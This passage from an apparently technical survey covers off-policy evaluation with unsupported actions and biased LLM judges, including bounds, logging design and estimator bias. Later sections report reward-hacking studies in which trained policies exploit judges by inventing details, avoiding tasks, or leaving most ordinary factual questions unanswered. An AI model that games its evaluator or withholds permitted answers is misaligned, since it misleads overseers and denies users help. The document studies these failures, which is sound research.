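Sachdeva and colleagues study three remedies. The simplest is to forbid unsupported actions and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. The help desk would then evaluate a policy that sends the short reply with probability $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$ and the detailed one with probability 0.57. The estimate is unbiased for this restricted policy, but the desk wanted to evaluate a different one, and the restricted policy can never offer a call. Running the restricted policy also requires the old policy's propensities for every new customer. After several rounds of updates, the system would have to consult every earlier policy.

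Another remedy keeps the policy as it is and adds an assumed reward for each unsupported action to the IPS estimate. The bias is the average error of those assumed rewards, weighted by the target policy's probabilities, as in the doubly robust case. The cautious version assumes the lowest possible reward, which on a 0-to-1 scale gives ordinary IPS. The optimistic version fits a regression to the logged rewards and assumes that it extrapolates to the unsupported actions. A judge's score could replace the regression's prediction, but it would introduce the judge's bias.

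The last remedy is to exclude policies whose unsupported mass $m$ exceeds some limit $\kappa$. This is practical because the average weight has expectation $1-m$ and requires only the recorded propensities. An analyst can enforce the limit by adding a constant $k$ to every reward before computing IPS. This adds $k$ times the average weight to the estimate, or $k(1-m)$ in expectation, so the added amount falls by $k$ for each unit of unsupported mass. The reward shift that caused trouble earlier therefore serves here as a penalty, and the analyst sets its size by choosing $k$.

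If the application sets no limit, the analyst must choose $k$ by estimating the value of the resulting policies. To stand in for the missing rewards, Sachdeva and colleagues propose MinSup, which builds a policy that takes the logging policy's rarest actions, with no weight above 100, and uses that policy's IPS value as the reward for the unsupported mass. The idea is that rare actions resemble missing ones more than common actions do. At the help desk the rarest reply is the detailed one, so MinSup would give calls a reward of 0.75 and the new policy a value of 0.675.

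They tested the remedies on two datasets converted into logs. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the action is a label and the reward is 1 if the label is right. The logging policy was a briefly trained network with 57% accuracy. In a credit-card dataset, they discarded the fraud labels, used 20 features as the context and treated the other 8 as the rewards of eight actions. They set every propensity below 0.01 to zero and made the logging policy increasingly concentrated, so that more actions lost support.

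These experiments measured how good a policy each method could learn, which tests the estimators indirectly. Plain IPS got worse on both datasets as support shrank, and much worse when the researchers shifted the rewards from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 0]$. Forbidding unsupported actions also did badly, probably because it removed many of the best ones, and it gained the least from additional data. Limiting the policies and using the doubly robust estimator both worked well. With 43% of actions unsupported in CIFAR-10, the policy-limiting method with MinSup learned a policy with 88.4% accuracy. With 81% unsupported, it reached 84.7%, compared with 85.2% when the researchers chose $k$ with full knowledge of the rewards.

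The doubly robust estimator did well because the regression was good. When the researchers withheld some input features from the regression, the doubly robust estimator, the direct method and regression-based filling all did substantially worse. The policy-limiting method was unaffected because it doesn't use a regression. An analyst can't detect this failure from the log, since the regression can fit every supported action well and still be wrong about the unsupported ones.

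Limiting the policies suits a firm that is searching for a better policy and can choose among many. It is less useful to an evaluator who wants the value of one new policy. If $m$ is too high, the evaluator can conclude from this method only that the log can't support the evaluation.

### Bounds on the value

An evaluator can report a range instead of guessing the missing rewards. If every reward lies between $\ell$ and $u$, the unsupported actions contribute between $m\ell$ and $mu$ to the policy's value. The value then lies in an interval of width $m(u-\ell)$, whose endpoints are called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. For the help desk's new policy, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75. More data of the same kind makes the estimates of the endpoints more precise but doesn't narrow the interval.

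The old policy's value of 0.55 lies inside that interval, so the log isn't enough to establish that the new policy is better. It does show that the new policy is better if $0.45 + 0.3\,q > 0.55$, where $q$ is the success rate of calls, so calls need to solve more than a third of problems. A manager may be able to judge whether they do from experience or from a few trial calls.

Narrower bounds require another assumption. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that an action has similar rewards in similar contexts. Formally, the true reward of each action is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$:

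$$|q(x,a) - q(x',a)| \le L\, d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two contexts. Their method splits the policy value into a supported part and an unsupported part. It estimates the supported part with IPS or one of the other weighted estimators. For the unsupported part, it fits a smooth model of each action's reward in the contexts where the logging policy does take that action. Each such context $x_j$ limits the reward in an unsupported context $x_i$, and the method keeps the tightest limits:

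$$\max_j\big[\hat q(x_j,a) - L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big] \;\le\; q(x_i,a) \;\le\; \min_j\big[\hat q(x_j,a) + L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big].$$

It then averages these limits over the contexts, weighted by the target policy's probabilities. Suppose the desk does offer calls to its premium customers, and these calls solve 85% of problems. If ordinary customers are a distance of 0.1 from premium ones and $L = 1$, calls to ordinary customers must solve between 75% and 95%. The new policy's value for ordinary customers then lies between 0.675 and 0.735, which is enough to prefer it to the old one.

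In general, finding the tightest bounds under such assumptions requires solving a large optimization problem with a constraint for every pair of contexts. Khan and colleagues prove that the simple formula solves it because, by the triangle inequality, a limit that passes through another unsupported context is never tighter than the direct one. This reduces the computation from the order of $n^5$ steps, in the worst case, to $n^2$.

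They tested the bounds on an hour of traffic from the Yahoo front page in 2009, when the site showed articles at random. From this they simulated a logging policy that showed some users only the more promising half of the articles, which left about 10,000 records. The target policies showed all articles to more of these users, leaving 4.3% to 16.8% of records without overlap. With $L = 1$ and click rates limited to between 0 and 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. A fitted model without bounds overestimated the policies' values, and the intervals were widest where its predictions were furthest off.

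The result depends on $L$, and the data can only rule out values that are too small. In a second experiment, on a dataset with four classes of yeast proteins, the intervals from 10,000 records contained the true value, give or take 0.01, in 98% of repetitions for $L = 5$. For $L = 1$, the fitted model broke the smoothness assumption every time, so no valid interval existed. The slopes of the fitted model in supported contexts give a lower limit for $L$, but rewards may change faster in contexts the log doesn't cover. Khan and colleagues advise evaluators to start from the decision and ask which values of $L$ would support it. For example, one of the Yahoo policies had a click rate of at least 4.5% provided that $L$ was no more than 0.5, and someone who knows the site can consider whether that limit on $L$ is plausible.

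Assuming that rewards vary smoothly across contexts also doesn't help with an action that the logging policy never took in any context. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes these *new actions* from actions that are missing only in some contexts. For a new action, the evaluator has only the Manski bounds unless they also assume that similar actions have similar rewards. Smoothness assumptions give loose bounds for text, because most points are far apart in spaces with very many dimensions.

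### Impossible actions and rare ones

An action can be missing from a log because the logging policy could not take it, or because it was so unlikely that it never came up. More data from the same policy helps only in the second case.

A language model may be unable to produce a particular response for several reasons. A model without a search tool can't produce an answer that quotes today's search results. Many systems also truncate sampling by discarding all but the most probable candidates before drawing each token. A response that contains even one discarded token has probability zero. If each token of the target model's text has a 0.1% chance of being one the old system would have discarded, 39% of its 500-token responses are unsupported. A system with deterministic decoding always takes the most probable token and so produces only one response per prompt, which leaves nearly all of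 a different model's responses unsupported.

An evaluator who still has the old model and its settings can measure $m$ by drawing responses from the target model and checking how many have probability zero under the old one. This avoids relying on the average weight, which in a finite log can't distinguish impossible actions from rare ones.

The average weight can be badly misleading, as advertising data show. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released more than 100 million records from Criteo, which fills advertising banners with products. The system chose products at random with recorded propensities. Every arrangement had a positive probability, so the unsupported mass was zero for any target policy and the average weight should have been close to 1. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, it was 0.98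 on banners with one product, but 0.37 on banners with five and 0.51 on banners with six.

A five-product banner can have up to 254 million arrangements, but the log held about 3 million records of such banners. The uniform policy spreads its probability over arrangements that the logging policy almost never chose. Most of these arrangements never appeared in the log, where they would have had enormous weights. The 99% confidence intervals didn't help, since the one for five products ran from 0.26 to 0.49, far below the true value of 1.

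Self-normalized IPS also failed on these banners. It estimated a click rate of 1.57% for random products, compared with 1.26% for the logging policy. On one-product banners, where the estimates were more dependable, random products did worse than the logging policy. Dividing by the average weight of 0.37 inflated the estimate because it treated the missing arrangements as if they were as good as the ones in the logs. The simulated catalog from the first section is a more extreme case. When the logs contain no relevant record, the average weight is exactly zero, as if the whole target policy were unsupported.

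Deterministic logging policies are common outside language modeling too, and some evaluation methods use randomness from another source, such as users' clicks. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) consider a site that shows each user a ranked list of items. Their example has three items and six possible rankings, and the logging policy always shows the same one. The target policy chooses that ranking only 10% of the time, so 90% of its choices are unsupported. But a user may click any item in the list, so Tanaka and colleagues reweight by the probability of a click on each item instead of the probability of each ranking. The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy also has some chance of a click under the old one, and if what happens after a click depends only on the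 user and the item. In simulations, its squared error was much lower than that of the usual estimators, but some bias remained on real video data when both policies were deterministic. The method relies on users seeing several items at once, which a log with one response per prompt doesn't provide.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses the contexts near a decision boundary. If a shop sends coupons only to customers whose scores exceed a threshold, customers just above and just below it are nearly identical, but only those above it receive coupons. Comparing the two groups reveals the coupon's effect near the threshold. To evaluate a policy that differs from the logging policy elsewhere, the method relies on the strong assumption that the difference in reward between any two actions is the same in every context. In a simulation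 that satisfied this assumption, with a deterministic logging policy and 50,000 records, the bias was about 0.05, compared with 0.34 for a direct method with a misspecified model.

They applied the method to the online marketplace Mercari, which sent coupons to the 80% of eligible customers with the highest predicted effect. Customers who received a coupon spent less than those who didn't, because the company had targeted people who were unlikely to buy. Near the threshold, the coupon appeared to raise spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how wide a band of customers the estimate used. The narrowest band had too few customers for a conclusive estimate. If the effect varies between customers, this result supports lowering the threshold slightly but provides little evidence about larger changes.

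*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) handles deterministic logging and new actions by using records from other domains, such as hospitals or countries where the logging policy was different. This works only if such logs exist and their rewards also apply in the target domain.

### Designing the log in advance

A firm that knows it will want to evaluate new policies can choose its logging policy accordingly. Douglas and colleagues derive the choices that minimize the mean squared error of IPS, which is the squared bias plus the variance, for rewards of 0 or 1. If the target policy and the true rewards are known, the best logging policy that leaves no action unsupported is

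$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x) \propto \pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{q(x,a)}.$$

This logging policy can take every action the target policy might take, and it favors actions with high rewards because a success with a large weight moves the estimate most. For the help desk's new policy, the formula gives probabilities of 0.25 for the short reply, 0.41 for the detailed reply and 0.34 for the call. The variance of the estimate is then about 5% lower than if the desk ran the new policy and averaged the results. The desk also solves slightly more problems during the logging period, 74% instead of 72%.

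The formula depends on what the firm knows. If the firm knows the target policy but not the rewards, running the target policy minimizes the worst-case error. If it knows neither, it should choose actions uniformly at random, though this may send customers many bad replies. A firm with several candidate policies can replace $\pi(a\mid x)$ in the formula with the square root of the average squared probability across candidates. Suppose one of two equally likely candidates offers calls 30% of the time and the other never does. The formula then uses 0.21 for calls, above the plain average of 0.15, and neither candidate has any unsupported mass.

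Covering every action isn't always worth the variance. Douglas and colleagues show that including an action reduces the error if its propensity exceeds

$$\frac{1}{q(x,a)\,\big(n\Pr(x)+1\big)}.$$

With 1,000 records and a single kind of question, offering a call to about one customer in 900 is enough. With 100 equally common kinds of question, the threshold rises to about one customer in ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an action below the threshold may still be worth including.

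Their simulations with 100,000 actions show how much a firm can reduce error by leaving some actions out of its logging policy. The target policy chose evenly among 200 actions with high rewards. With 1,000 records, the best logging policy that chose evenly among a limited number of top actions gave a squared error about one-fiftieth that of the best softmax policy, which assigns every action some probability. But an estimate can have low squared error and still be uninformative. If the logging policy takes none of the target's actions, for example, the estimate is always zero, so it has no variance. Douglas and colleagues therefore require full coverage in their main results.

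In practice the firm has only predictions of the rewards when it designs the log, and errors in those predictions increase the variance of the later estimate. In simulations with noisy predictions, the supposedly optimal logging policy could do better or worse than running the target policy, depending on the amount of noise. The remedy is to shrink each prediction toward the average prediction for its context. The best amount of shrinkage is the share of the predictions' variance that is noise, which the firm can estimate from older records that it didn't use to fit the predictions:

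$$\text{shrinkage} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat q, r)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q)}.$$

If the covariance is 0.03 and the variance 0.04, the shrinkage is 0.25, and a prediction of 0.9 in a context with an average of 0.7 becomes 0.85. If the predictions are pure noise, the shrinkage is 1, so all actions have the same predicted reward and the formula gives the target policy as the logging policy. With this correction, the designed logging policy had a lower error than running the target policy at every simulated noise level.

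Prediction errors at this stage make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because IPS uses the rewards that the firm later observes. The exception is a mistaken prediction of exactly zero, because the formula then gives the action a propensity of zero and leaves it unsupported. Shrinkage prevents this as long as the average prediction for the context is positive.

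## How the two errors combine

Stored conversations with an old language model usually have both faults. A judge scored the responses, and the new model can write responses that the old one never would. To add up the errors, split the target policy's value into the parts that supported and unsupported actions earn, and split the average judge bias in the same way:

$$Q_S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)}\pi\,q\Big],\quad Q_U = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi\,q\Big],\quad B_S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)}\pi\,b\Big],\quad B_U = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi\,b\Big].$$

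The policy value is $Q_S + Q_U$. If a judge scored all of the target policy's actions, the average score would be $Q_S + Q_U + B_S + B_U$.

### The joint bias

IPS on judged labels covers only the logged actions, so its expected value is $Q_S + B_S$ and its bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}] - V(\pi) = B_S - Q_U.$$

Self-normalized IPS divides by the average weight, which converges to $1-m$. Let $\bar b_S = B_S/(1-m)$ and $\bar q_S = Q_S/(1-m)$ be the average judge bias and true reward over the supported actions, and $\bar q_U = Q_U/m$ the average true reward over the unsupported ones. The bias then converges to

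$$\frac{Q_S+B_S}{1-m} - (Q_S+Q_U) = \bar b_S + m\,(\bar q_S - \bar q_U).$$

The doubly robust estimator can use the judge as its reward model and reference labels as the logged rewards. Its direct part has expected value $Q_S+Q_U+B_S+B_U$. The weighted residuals (reference label minus judge score) average $-B_S$, which cancels $B_S$ and leaves a bias of $B_U$. If the judge had also supplied the logged rewards, the residuals would average zero and the bias would be $B_S+B_U$.

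Suppose a help desk has three replies, and its old policy never sent reply C:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| True reward | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Judge score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Judge bias | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The target policy's value is $0.2\times 0.7 + 0.4\times 0.5 + 0.4\times 0.6 = 0.58$, and the logging policy's is $0.8\times 0.7 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.66$. The unsupported mass is 0.4. The four quantities are $Q_S = 0.34$, $Q_U = 0.24$, $B_S = 0.08$ and $B_U = 0.12$. With unlimited data, the estimates are:

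| Estimator | Labels in the log | Target policy | Error | Logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | True | 0.34 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| IPS | Judged | 0.42 | −0.16 | 0.70 |
| Self-normalized IPS | True | 0.567 | −0.013 | 0.66 |
| Self-normalized IPS | Judged | 0.70 | +0.12 | 0.70 |
| Judge alone | None needed | 0.78 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Judge plus unweighted residual | Reference | 0.74 | +0.16 | 0.66 |
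| Judge plus weighted residual | Reference | 0.70 | +0.12 | 0.66 |
| Truth | | 0.58 | | 0.66 |

Xiang and colleagues describe both residual corrections for language models. The unweighted one subtracts the judge's average bias on the old policy's replies, which is $0.2\times 0.2 = 0.04$. The weighted one, the doubly robust estimator, gives reply B its weight of 2 and so subtracts 0.08. Neither can correct the judge's score for reply C.

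Self-normalized IPS on judged labels and the doubly robust estimator both have an error of +0.12, but for different reasons. The IPS error is 0.133 from the judge's bias on the supported replies minus 0.013 from the missing reply. The doubly robust error comes entirely from the judge's bias on reply C. More accurate labels in the log would fix the IPS error but would not change the doubly robust error.

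### When better labels make the estimate worse

Replacing the judged labels with true ones moves the IPS estimate from 0.42 to 0.34, further from the true value of 0.58. The judge scored reply B too high, which partly made up for the missing reward of reply C. In general, judged labels give IPS a smaller error than true labels whenever

$$0 < B_S < 2\,Q_U.$$

Here $2Q_U$ is 0.48, so even a judge that inflated rewards much more would have improved the estimate. An evaluator who chose the judge whose labels brought IPS closest to a known live result could therefore choose the worse one.

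The cancellation disappears if the desk records rewards as −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. After conversion back to the original scale, the estimate is 0.74 with true labels and 0.82 with automated ones. Both errors now push the estimate up, so more accurate labels bring it closer to the true value.

Self-normalized IPS doesn't depend on the scale. With true labels, its estimate in the example is almost correct, but only because reply C's true reward of 0.6 is close to the supported replies' average of 0.567. If reply C had solved 90% of problems, the estimate would have been the same, but the error would have been ten times as large.

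### When the judge reverses the order of two policies

The judge's average score is 0.78 for the target policy and 0.70 for the logging policy, although the target policy's true value is 0.08 lower than the logging policy's. Both residual corrections, which use reference labels from the log, lower the logging policy's estimate to its true value of 0.66. But they still rank the target policy higher, with an estimate of 0.74 or 0.70 depending on the correction.

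The error in the judged comparison has two parts. Let $\bar b_0$ be the average judge bias under the logging policy, and $\bar b_U = B_U/m$ the average over the unsupported actions. Then

$$\text{judged gap} - \text{true gap} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w, b) + m\,(\bar b_U - \bar b_0).$$

The covariance is taken over the logged actions and is positive when the judge's bias is higher for the actions that the target policy favors. In the example, the covariance is 0.056 and the second term is $0.4\times(0.3-0.04) = 0.104$. Together, the two terms turn a true gap of −0.08 into a judged gap of +0.08. Reference labels in the log are enough to estimate the covariance and $\bar b_0$, but not $\bar b_U$.

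A similar covariance appears when an evaluator corrects a judge's yes/no verdicts with error rates measured on another policy. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) study language-model agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. They assume that the judge's error rates depend on features of the run, such as its length, but not on which agent produced it. The judge's sensitivity for a new agent then differs from the measured sensitivity by the covariance, among successful runs, between the importance weight and the judge's sensitivity. After the correction, a judge with low but constant accuracy causes no bias, while a more accurate judge can cause a large bias if its errors are concentrated in runs the new agent produces more often.

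In practice, missing actions can make the label errors larger, and label errors can influence which actions are missing. The formulas so far leave out these effects because they add the two errors as fixed quantities.

### Reward models that extrapolate the judge's bias

Analysts often fit a reward model to the log and use it to predict the rewards of missing actions. If a judge supplied the labels, a doubly robust estimator with this model has the bias

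$$B_S + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

The prediction $\hat q$ for an unsupported action combines the error the model would make with true labels and the judge bias it learned from the log. For linear regression, the total error is exactly the sum of these two, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels.

Suppose a log contains replies of 100 and 200 words, and the judge scores the short ones 0.05 too low and the long ones 0.10 too high. In a linear regression of score on length, this bias increases the slope by 0.15 per 100 words. The predicted score for a 400-word reply is then 0.40 too high, four times the largest bias in the log. If the target policy writes such replies 30% of the time, the error in their predicted scores raises the estimate of the policy's value by 0.12.

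The source of the labels matters more in the correction than in the reward model. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang et al., 2024) examines this in health care, where experts can predict how patients would have responded to treatments they didn't receive. Suppose the predictions are biased but the recorded outcomes and propensities are correct. With full support, a doubly robust estimator remains unbiased if it uses the predictions only to fit the reward model. If the predictions also enter the weighted correction, their bias carries into the estimate. Without full support, the estimator is not guaranteed to be unbiased even if it uses the predictions only to fit the reward model.

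### Rare actions with noisy labels

Letting the logging policy occasionally take the missing actions removes the missing-action bias but gives the few resulting records very large weights. If the help desk had sent reply C once in 1,000 cases, each record of it would have a weight of $0.4/0.001 = 400$. A log of 1,000 records would contain about one such record, and a wrong yes/no verdict on it would move the IPS estimate by 0.4.

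Reply C alone contributes 160 to the average squared weight, which multiplies the variance of the judge's random error. If that error has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.3$ per label, then with 1,000 records it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 to the estimate. Without any records of reply C, this would fall to 0.009, but the estimate would be biased.

A better reward model doesn't reduce the variance that reward noise adds to the estimate. In Mandyam and colleagues' variance formulas, the term for the squared weight times the reward noise is the same for IPS and the doubly robust estimator. The reward model reduces only the variation that comes from differences between the actions' average rewards.

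Large weights cause a similar problem when the judge always gives the same text the same score. If three responses carry most of the weight, the judge's errors on those three determine the result instead of canceling out across many responses.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate turns the noise into an upward bias. If 20 equally good policies have independent estimates with a standard deviation of 0.12, the highest estimate will be about 0.22 too high on average. Policies far from the logging policy have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to rank first by chance.

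Large weights also limit attempts to correct a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model fitted to comparisons between an old model's responses. If the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old responses generally differs from the one that best fits the new model's responses, even with unlimited labels. To address this, the paper refits the reward model with importance weights.

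Each comparison involves two responses, so its weight is the product of their importance weights. If both responses have weights of 10, the comparison has a weight of 100. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the refitted model's error that grows in proportion to the largest such weight. Their experiments on summarization and chatbot tasks also used weights flattened to limit the variance. In these experiments, refitting needed no new labels and produced better policies than standard training. The method still requires every new response to be possible under the old model.

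### Training a policy against the judge

So far the target policy has been chosen independently of the judge. But developers often train a model to score well with a judge, or generate many candidate responses and keep those with the highest scores. Both practices favor responses that the judge scores too high.

A standard form of training maximizes the judge's score minus a penalty for moving away from the old model. The best policy under this objective is

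$$\pi(a\mid x) \propto \pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{s(x,a)/\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Within a context, the importance weight is therefore proportional to $e^{s/\lambda}$. Since $s$ is the true reward plus the judge bias, a response with a higher bias gets a larger weight than an equally good response with a lower one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The old model writes them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The judge's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. Suppose that this feature is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the other two, which gives scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64:

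| Policy | Share of the rare response | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate training ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong training ($\lambda = 0.02$) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because the judge correctly ranks the first response above the second. After strong training, the model mostly writes the worst response, which makes up 2% of the log and has a weight of 43. This formula never gives probability to a response that the old model couldn't write, but a response that is rare enough will be missing from any log of realistic size.

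Not every judge error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the responses correctly, so picking the highest-scoring response can't systematically lower quality. Depending on how the error is distributed, true quality can keep rising, peak or fall from the start as the number of candidate responses grows.

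### Experiments on over-optimization

*Over-optimization* is training that raises the judge's score without a matching gain in true quality. Most experiments estimate true quality with a stronger model or a more detailed grading scheme instead of human labels.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models and used two larger reward models as the reference. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in the small reward models' scores did not appear in the reference scores. Measuring the improvement with the small reward models would therefore have overstated it by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. The reference scores stopped rising but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

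Whether training made policies invent more or fewer details depended on the reward model. One reward model gave high scores to confident, specific answers. Policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases when asked about nonexistent books, laws and companies, up from 83% to 95% before training. The other gave high scores to replies that looked diligent. Policies trained against it invented details in only 17% to 30% of cases, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

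Neither reward model penalized or rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer, and this behavior did not become more common during training. These results fit the covariance formula because training amplified the behaviors that the judge scored too high relative to the alternatives, but not the one it only failed to penalize.

True quality fell in other experiments:

- In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a grading checklist reached a peak reference score of 31.2% on a different set of medical questions at about step 240. The score then declined while the checklist score rose to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell by 22 points from its peak.
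- *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points during training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 changed the other way. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and the judged reward rose.

The judge's accuracy on old responses doesn't predict these failures well. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyzes reward models that misrank different parts of the quality range. Errors among the best responses cause most of the harm, because training concentrates on high-scoring responses. A reward model that correctly ranks only the top 10% can guide moderate training almost as well as a perfect one. An older, weaker model produces few responses in that range, so a test on its logged responses can miss these errors.

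Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar mismatch. They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the larger judge only slightly more than judges that scored immediately. But the two kinds of judge had very different effects when used to train policies. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges earned more reward from those judges while their scores from the larger judge fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored well with the larger judge.

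Those high scores were misleading because the policies had learned to avoid the task in a way that both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b accepted. A small model trained this way also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. If the reference labels come from a stronger model that makes the same mistakes as the small judge, the residuals are close to zero and the correction has almost no effect. Human checks on the new policy's own responses would reveal the problem.

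Training the judge on more data reduces the gap between its scores and the reference. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 responses by judged reward, 42% of the gain in judged reward did not appear in the reference scores for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000. New labels on the current policy's responses also help, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining brings diminishing gains.

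### Whether poor overlap reveals an exploited judge

The forum post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tested whether a very low effective sample size is a sign that a policy exploits its judge, as it might be if training against the judge moves the policy away from the logs. The test used a model of 0.5 billion parameters that played a word-guessing game, with logs of 2,000 games by one policy. For all three policies that exploited a flawed score, the effective sample size as a fraction of the log was 0.00, rounded to two decimals.

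The author withdrew the idea after two further tests. A policy that had really improved had an effective sample size of 0.03, below the cutoff of 0.05 for a usable estimate. A policy that had become worse without exploiting the score had an effective sample size of 0.12, and IPS estimated its score to within 0.01. The author removed a fourth exploiting policy from the results because its apparent loss of quality did not recur in two repetitions. None of the six statistics computed from the logs passed the author's test for detecting exploitation separately from distance.

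This is weak evidence either way. The evaluation used one random seed, and all seven attempts to produce exploitation by ordinary training failed, so the author used a script to teach it to the policies.

### One interval for both errors

An evaluator who can't remove either error can bound both. Suppose that the judge's average bias over the supported actions is at most $\Gamma$ in either direction, and that true rewards lie between $\ell$ and $u$. With unlimited data, the policy value then satisfies

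$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} - (1-m)\,\Gamma + m\,\ell \;\le\; V(\pi) \;\le\; \hat V_{\text{IPS}} + (1-m)\,\Gamma + m\,u.$$

The interval's width is $2(1-m)\Gamma + m(u-\ell)$. In the three-reply example, the judged IPS estimate is 0.42. With $\Gamma = 0.2$, the supported replies contribute between 0.30 and 0.54, and reply C contributes between 0 and 0.4. The value therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.94.

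Better information about either part narrows the interval. Reference labels in the log fix the supported part at 0.34. If the evaluator can also limit the judge's bias on reply C to 0.3, its judged score of 0.9 implies a true reward between 0.6 and 1, so it contributes between 0.24 and 0.40:

| Labels in the log | Limit on reply C | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged, bias at most 0.2 | Reward between 0 and 1 | 0.30 to 0.94 | 0.64 |
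| Judged, bias at most 0.2 | Judge score, bias at most 0.3 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Reference | Reward between 0 and 1 | 0.34 to 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Reference | Judge score, bias at most 0.3 | 0.58 to 0.74 | 0.16 |

All four intervals contain the true value of 0.58. They also contain the logging policy's value of 0.66, so none of them settles which policy is better.

With a finite log, treating rare actions as missing can give a narrower interval. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, do this for the effects of medical treatments. They estimate the effect for patients whose chance of treatment is neither too low nor too high, and assume the worst and best cases for the rest. A higher cutoff means assuming the worst and best cases for more patients, but it removes the largest weights. Their method computes intervals for many cutoffs at once and adjusts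 them so that the researcher can report the narrowest. If the help desk had sent reply C once in 1,000 cases, the judge's noise alone would give a 95% interval roughly 0.47 wide. Ignoring those records and using only the limits on the reward would give a range 0.40 wide.

The bound $\Gamma$ has to come from reference labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on a yes/no judge's error rates from a small labeled sample. If the judge accepts 45 of 50 good responses, a 75% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.83 to 0.93. The paper uses these limits to reduce the variance of an estimate, accepting some bias when the limits are wrong. A 75% interval misses a quarter of the time, so an interval meant to contain the true value needs wider limits. At 95%, they are about 0.79 and 0.96.

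Labels from the log also provide no direct evidence about unsupported actions. In the example, they would show biases of 0 and 0.2 on the logged replies. An evaluator who assumed that 0.2 was also the limit for reply C would get an interval from 0.62 to 0.74, which excludes the true value. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly warns that statistical tests that assume limits on a judge's error rates can produce too many false positives if the judge is worse than assumed.

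Where nobody has measured the judge's errors, Ameur and colleagues allow the success rate to be anything from 0 to 1. In an example with four types of run, reference labels covered 80% of the new agent's runs, and those runs contributed 0.445 to its success rate. The other 20% could add between 0 and 0.2, so the interval was 0.445 to 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Applying the judge's error rates from short runs to the others gave 0.431, which is below the interval.

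Finer categories make the judge's errors more uniform within each category but leave more categories without enough labels. With 48 categories and a minimum of five labeled successes and five labeled failures in each, 600 labels covered on average 21% of an agent's runs, and 4,800 covered 80%. The corresponding intervals would be about 0.79 and 0.20 wide, before sampling error.

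## Using judged rewards for actions that were never logged

A log has no outcome for an action that the logging policy didn't take, but a person or a model may be able to guess it. A clinician can predict how a patient would have done on a different dose, and a judge can score a reply that the help desk never sent. Researchers call such a guess a *counterfactual annotation*. Most methods for using these annotations come from health care, where the list of possible treatments is short and the log holds the true outcomes of the treatments that patients received. In that setting, judge bias $b(x,a)$ affects the estimate only through the annotations.

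### Annotations as extra records

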